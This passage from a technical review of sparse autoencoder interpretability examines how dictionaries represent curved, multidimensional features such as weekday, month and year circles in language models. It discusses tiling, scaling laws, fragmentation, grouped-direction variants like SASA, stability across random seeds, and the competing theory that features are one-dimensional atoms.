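Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with two elements on points spread evenly around a circle. Its coefficients cannot be negative, so the two elements alone can reconstruct only points in a wedge of the plane. The SAE also adds a learned constant vector to every reconstruction, and in this run that vector shifted the wedge so that it contained the whole circle. The circle touches each side of this right-angled wedge once, so each element is inactive at only one point.

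With ten elements, the constant was close to zero. The elements spread out around the circle, and only some of them were active on each point, a pattern researchers call tiling. Nothing about a circle favours one set of tiles over another, so the elements' directions are arbitrary.

Some trigonometry shows why extra elements help. Place n elements at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, and reconstruct each point exactly from its two neighbours:

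| Elements | Share of points on which each is active | Average sum of coefficients | Largest error using only one element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 20% | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 8% | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 2% | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Many SAEs penalise the sum of the coefficients (an ℓ1 penalty). This sum falls as the tiles get narrower but cannot fall below 1, and most of the decrease comes from the first ten or so elements. Other SAEs limit the number of active elements. With enough tiles, a single active element can approximate each point well, and the SAE can use the remaining active elements for other features.

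Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary elements by direction because many elements in one plane may rarely be active together, but some of them must point in similar directions.

In a test with two artificial circles, the data had ten dimensions and the SAE had 64 elements. Each element that remained in use lay almost exactly in the plane of one circle or the other. The test was easy because each data point lay on only one circle, whereas features in superposition would be combined in the same point.

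### Elements taken from rarer features

If dozens of elements can represent one circle, a large dictionary may use up its elements on a few common features. Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath model this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They treat training as an allocation problem in which each new element goes to the feature where it reduces the total loss most. A yes-or-no feature needs only one element, but the fiftieth element for a curved feature may still reduce the total loss more than the first element for a rare feature.

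They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n elements is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about seven times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million elements found 3 million features. The other 97 million elements all represented the curved feature.

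Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in practice, because nobody has measured α and β for real models. Some of their results suggest it may not. When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling, and the loss soon levelled off.

The encoder's form is a likely reason. Each element of such an SAE activates when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so the points that activate it lie on one side of a straight line. Such a line can cut off a narrow arc from a single circle. But a line that cuts off 18 degrees to either side at radius 1 cuts off 62 degrees to either side at radius 2 and misses a circle of radius 0.5 completely, so no threshold gives a narrow tile at every radius. The weekday, month and year clusters in GPT-2 vary in intensity in this way, so an SAE may learn fewer elements for them than for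 a perfect ring.

### How many directions one feature consumes

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on the number of elements. Suppose a feature has d dimensions, its values have length t, and the SAE may use at most k elements for it on any input. If k is less than d, reconstructing every value to within an error ε takes at least

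C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

elements, where C does not depend on ε. Once k reaches d, a basis of d elements is enough for perfect reconstruction. (This count allows negative coefficients.)

For a ring with one active element, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. This agrees with the trigonometric calculation, in which an error of 5 per cent requires 63 elements if the coefficients are non-negative. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 with one active element, by 4 with two and by 2 with three.

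The proof assumes that the feature's values fill a patch of the sphere of radius t in its subspace, which is a stronger condition than irreducibility. The curve that represents character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku occupies six dimensions but fills no patch of a sphere there, and halving the error on a smooth curve only about doubles the number of single dictionary elements it needs. A weekday feature with exactly seven values needs only seven elements. The bound therefore applies fully to features that vary in every direction within their subspace, but the best-studied examples in language models don't vary this way.

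A second result is that adding elements can lower the training loss even when the SAE already has enough to span the feature's subspace. Take two perpendicular elements in a plane and an ℓ1 penalty of λ per unit of coefficient. The best coefficients each fall short of the true coordinates by λ, because closing the rest of the gap would increase the penalty more than it reduced the reconstruction loss. The remaining error therefore points along a diagonal and has length 1.41λ. A new element along that diagonal at first reduces the reconstruction loss at a rate of 1.41λ while adding a penalty of only λ, so the total loss falls. Dalili and Mahdavi prove the same for any new direction in the feature's subspace, but only for the ℓ1 penalty. This reason to add elements does not apply to SAEs that fix the number of active elements.

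Those SAEs can still fragment features when few elements can be active per input. Dalili and Mahdavi trained them on artificial data with known subspaces and counted the elements that accounted for 90 per cent of each feature's reconstruction. With 64 active elements per input, 16-dimensional features took about 32 elements, or two per dimension, as expected if non-negative coefficients require separate elements for each direction and its opposite. With 32 active elements, the number rose to 647, while four-dimensional features stayed near eight. Weekdays and months need so few dimensions that a low limit on active elements may not alone explain why dictionaries split them.

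### Fragmentation in real dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curved feature. In *capture*, a small fixed group of elements spans the feature's subspace and represents every value. In *shattering*, different elements represent different regions of the feature and are rarely active together. In *dilution*, many overlapping elements jointly represent the feature, and no small group of them is enough.

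An idealised SAE provably captures a k-dimensional feature if k of its elements span the feature's subspace, the reconstruction is accurate, and no two elements have a cosine above 1/(2k − 1). For a plane, the limit is 1/3. Tiling a circle with ten evenly spaced elements exceeds this limit, since neighbouring elements have a cosine of 0.81. On artificial mixtures of circles, spheres, helices and other shapes, capture worked best with about four active elements per input. Using fewer led to shattering, and using more led to dilution.

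Five types of SAE were trained on Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active elements per token. The elements most useful for each feature were then added one at a time to measure how much of the feature's variance the group explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the group had as many elements as the feature had dimensions, which indicates dilution. For the feature representing calendar years, many SAEs had some elements that responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, and others that responded to the decade. Each of these elements has a recognisable meaning, but no single one shows that the years form a curve.

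Dalili and Mahdavi tried to avoid fragmentation by changing the SAE. Their version, SASA, replaces single elements with groups of directions. It limits the number of active groups but does not penalise individual coefficients within a group. In Mistral 7B, the main contributors to the representation of months were twelve elements in an ordinary SAE and two groups in SASA. One of those groups contained the complete ring in calendar order.

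An experiment on GPT-2 compared SASA with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of directions. It used one SASA group, or up to six single SAE elements, that detected a family of concepts such as weekdays to predict which member of the family the text mentioned. SASA's accuracy was 86 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the best ordinary SAE. But SASA's reconstructions preserved slightly less of GPT-2's performance (98.7 per cent, compared with 99.6 or more for the ordinary SAEs), and short descriptions predicted the activity of its groups less well.

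A group of directions is also not necessarily an irreducible feature. One six-dimensional SASA group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied separate regions. The group may be a mixture of several time features that the SAE placed together because there was room for them. S and M would be natural indices to compute for each group, without having to cluster elements first.

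### Dictionaries trained from different starting points

If the tiles of a circle are arbitrary, two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same plane but different elements in it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting values. They counted an element as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had an element whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, an element reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but most elements reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

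The unstable elements spanned similar subspaces from one SAE to the next. In artificial data with low-dimensional features, the SAEs also recovered each subspace but not the same directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that instability often means SAEs use different axes for the same subspace.

This is weaker evidence for planes in GPT-2 than it may seem. The unstable elements together spanned the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so the reproducible region was far larger than a plane. They also responded mostly to details such as punctuation and word fragments, and removing them had little effect. The test would also classify a tiled circle as stable. If another SAE has four evenly spaced elements in the same plane, every direction in that plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.707. The test can therefore detect arbitrary axes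 only in features with more dimensions or fewer tiles.

### Atoms instead of planes

Peng and colleagues defend the opposite view, that models build each activation from at most K of M one-dimensional features, which they call atoms. They assume that the atoms' strengths are non-negative and that any 2K atoms are linearly independent by a fixed margin, so that one can work out the strengths from the activation.

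If the atoms are also K-rich, meaning that their strengths combine in enough different ways, then any dictionary of the same size that describes every activation exactly with K elements at a time must contain the same atoms. No exact dictionary can use fewer than K active elements per input. An exact dictionary with fewer than M elements in total must sometimes use at least 2K at once.

K-richness resembles the requirement that a feature not be a mixture. For two atoms, it means that no finite set of lines through the origin covers the combinations of strengths that occur when exactly those two are active. Any distribution of strengths that gives every line probability zero is rich, because finitely many such lines have total probability zero. But a rich distribution can still be a mixture. If two atoms have equal strengths on half of their shared inputs and independent strengths on the other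 half, the combinations are rich, but half of the distribution lies on a line, which makes it a mixture.

Engels and colleagues apply their condition to the cloud of one candidate feature, while Peng and colleagues apply a similar condition to every possible combination of atoms. "Dog" and "cheerful" may together fill part of one plane, but "dog" also occurs with "question", and that pair fills part of another. The two planes meet in a single line, which is the direction for "dog", so recombination identifies the atoms. The two coordinates of a weekday ring always occur together, so no second plane crosses theirs in this way.

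### A weekday circle under the atomic theory

A perfect ring around the origin is impossible under the theory. If January and July contributed exactly opposite vectors, their sum would be zero, written as a combination of at most 2K atoms with positive strengths. This contradicts the linear independence of those atoms.

Real calendar features avoid this contradiction because they are closer to cones, whose points all lie on one side of the origin. Three atoms around a cone can produce every point on it, but all three would be active on nearly every point. The atoms would not be rich, since none would occur without the others. They would also not be unique, since rotating all three about the cone's axis would work equally well.

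Peng and colleagues offer a more natural description in their treatment of hierarchies, where a parent atom is active whenever one of its children is. The axis of the cone would be a parent atom for "day of the week", with seven child atoms for the individual days. If K is at least 2, any four atoms must be linearly independent, so the children could not all lie in one plane. If K is at least 4, the parent and children together must span eight dimensions, but a cone spans only three.

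The interventions on Mistral's early layers favour the cone, at least for what the model uses, because two coordinates were almost enough to set the starting day. This should have worked much less well if the seven days had important components outside the plane. The experiments covered only one kind of question, though.

Peng and colleagues reply to the evidence for curved features with two examples from Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns a text into a single vector. They trained an SAE with 131,072 elements and selected twelve that responded to months. For all 366 dates of the year, the activity of these twelve elements was enough to recover the curved shape that the dates form in the full embedding. Eight elements did the same for colours. Both recoveries used only which elements were active and how strongly, not the elements' directions.

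This shows that a dictionary of single directions can preserve a curved feature, but not that the directions are the model's own units. One would also expect an SAE that tiles a ring to produce twelve overlapping detectors around the year. Peng and colleagues chose the elements by inspecting them, so the examples do not show how easily one could find such a group without knowing the shape in advance.

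Their broader experiments are more informative. Across Gemini Embedding 2 and a second embedding model, about 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 elements had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 elements. Between SAEs trained on different texts, 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components. This counts against the view that SAE elements are mostly arbitrary. But a match again required a cosine of only 0.7, which tiles in a plane can easily reach. Matching elements by their activity is stricter, because a narrower tile is active on fewer inputs, but 60 to 66 per cent still matched.

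The theory also affects how researchers search for planes. Peng and colleagues argue that elements in small dictionaries often combine a parent with one of its children, so related elements have similar directions. In larger dictionaries, the parent and children should separate. Among elements for words beginning with particular letters, the median cosine fell from 0.14 to 0.01 as the SAE grew from 32,768 to 131,072 elements. If weekdays behave the same way, grouping elements by direction would no longer find them in a large enough dictionary.

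Counting elements at several dictionary sizes would help decide between atoms and tiles. Dates and colours are better for this than weekdays, because seven tight clusters would get about seven elements under either account. If months are atoms, the number of elements that respond to them should settle at about twelve as the dictionary grows. If the elements tile a continuous year, their number should keep growing, with each covering fewer dates, unless variation in intensity stops the tiling early. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions next on the internal activations of language models, where Engels and colleagues found the circles.
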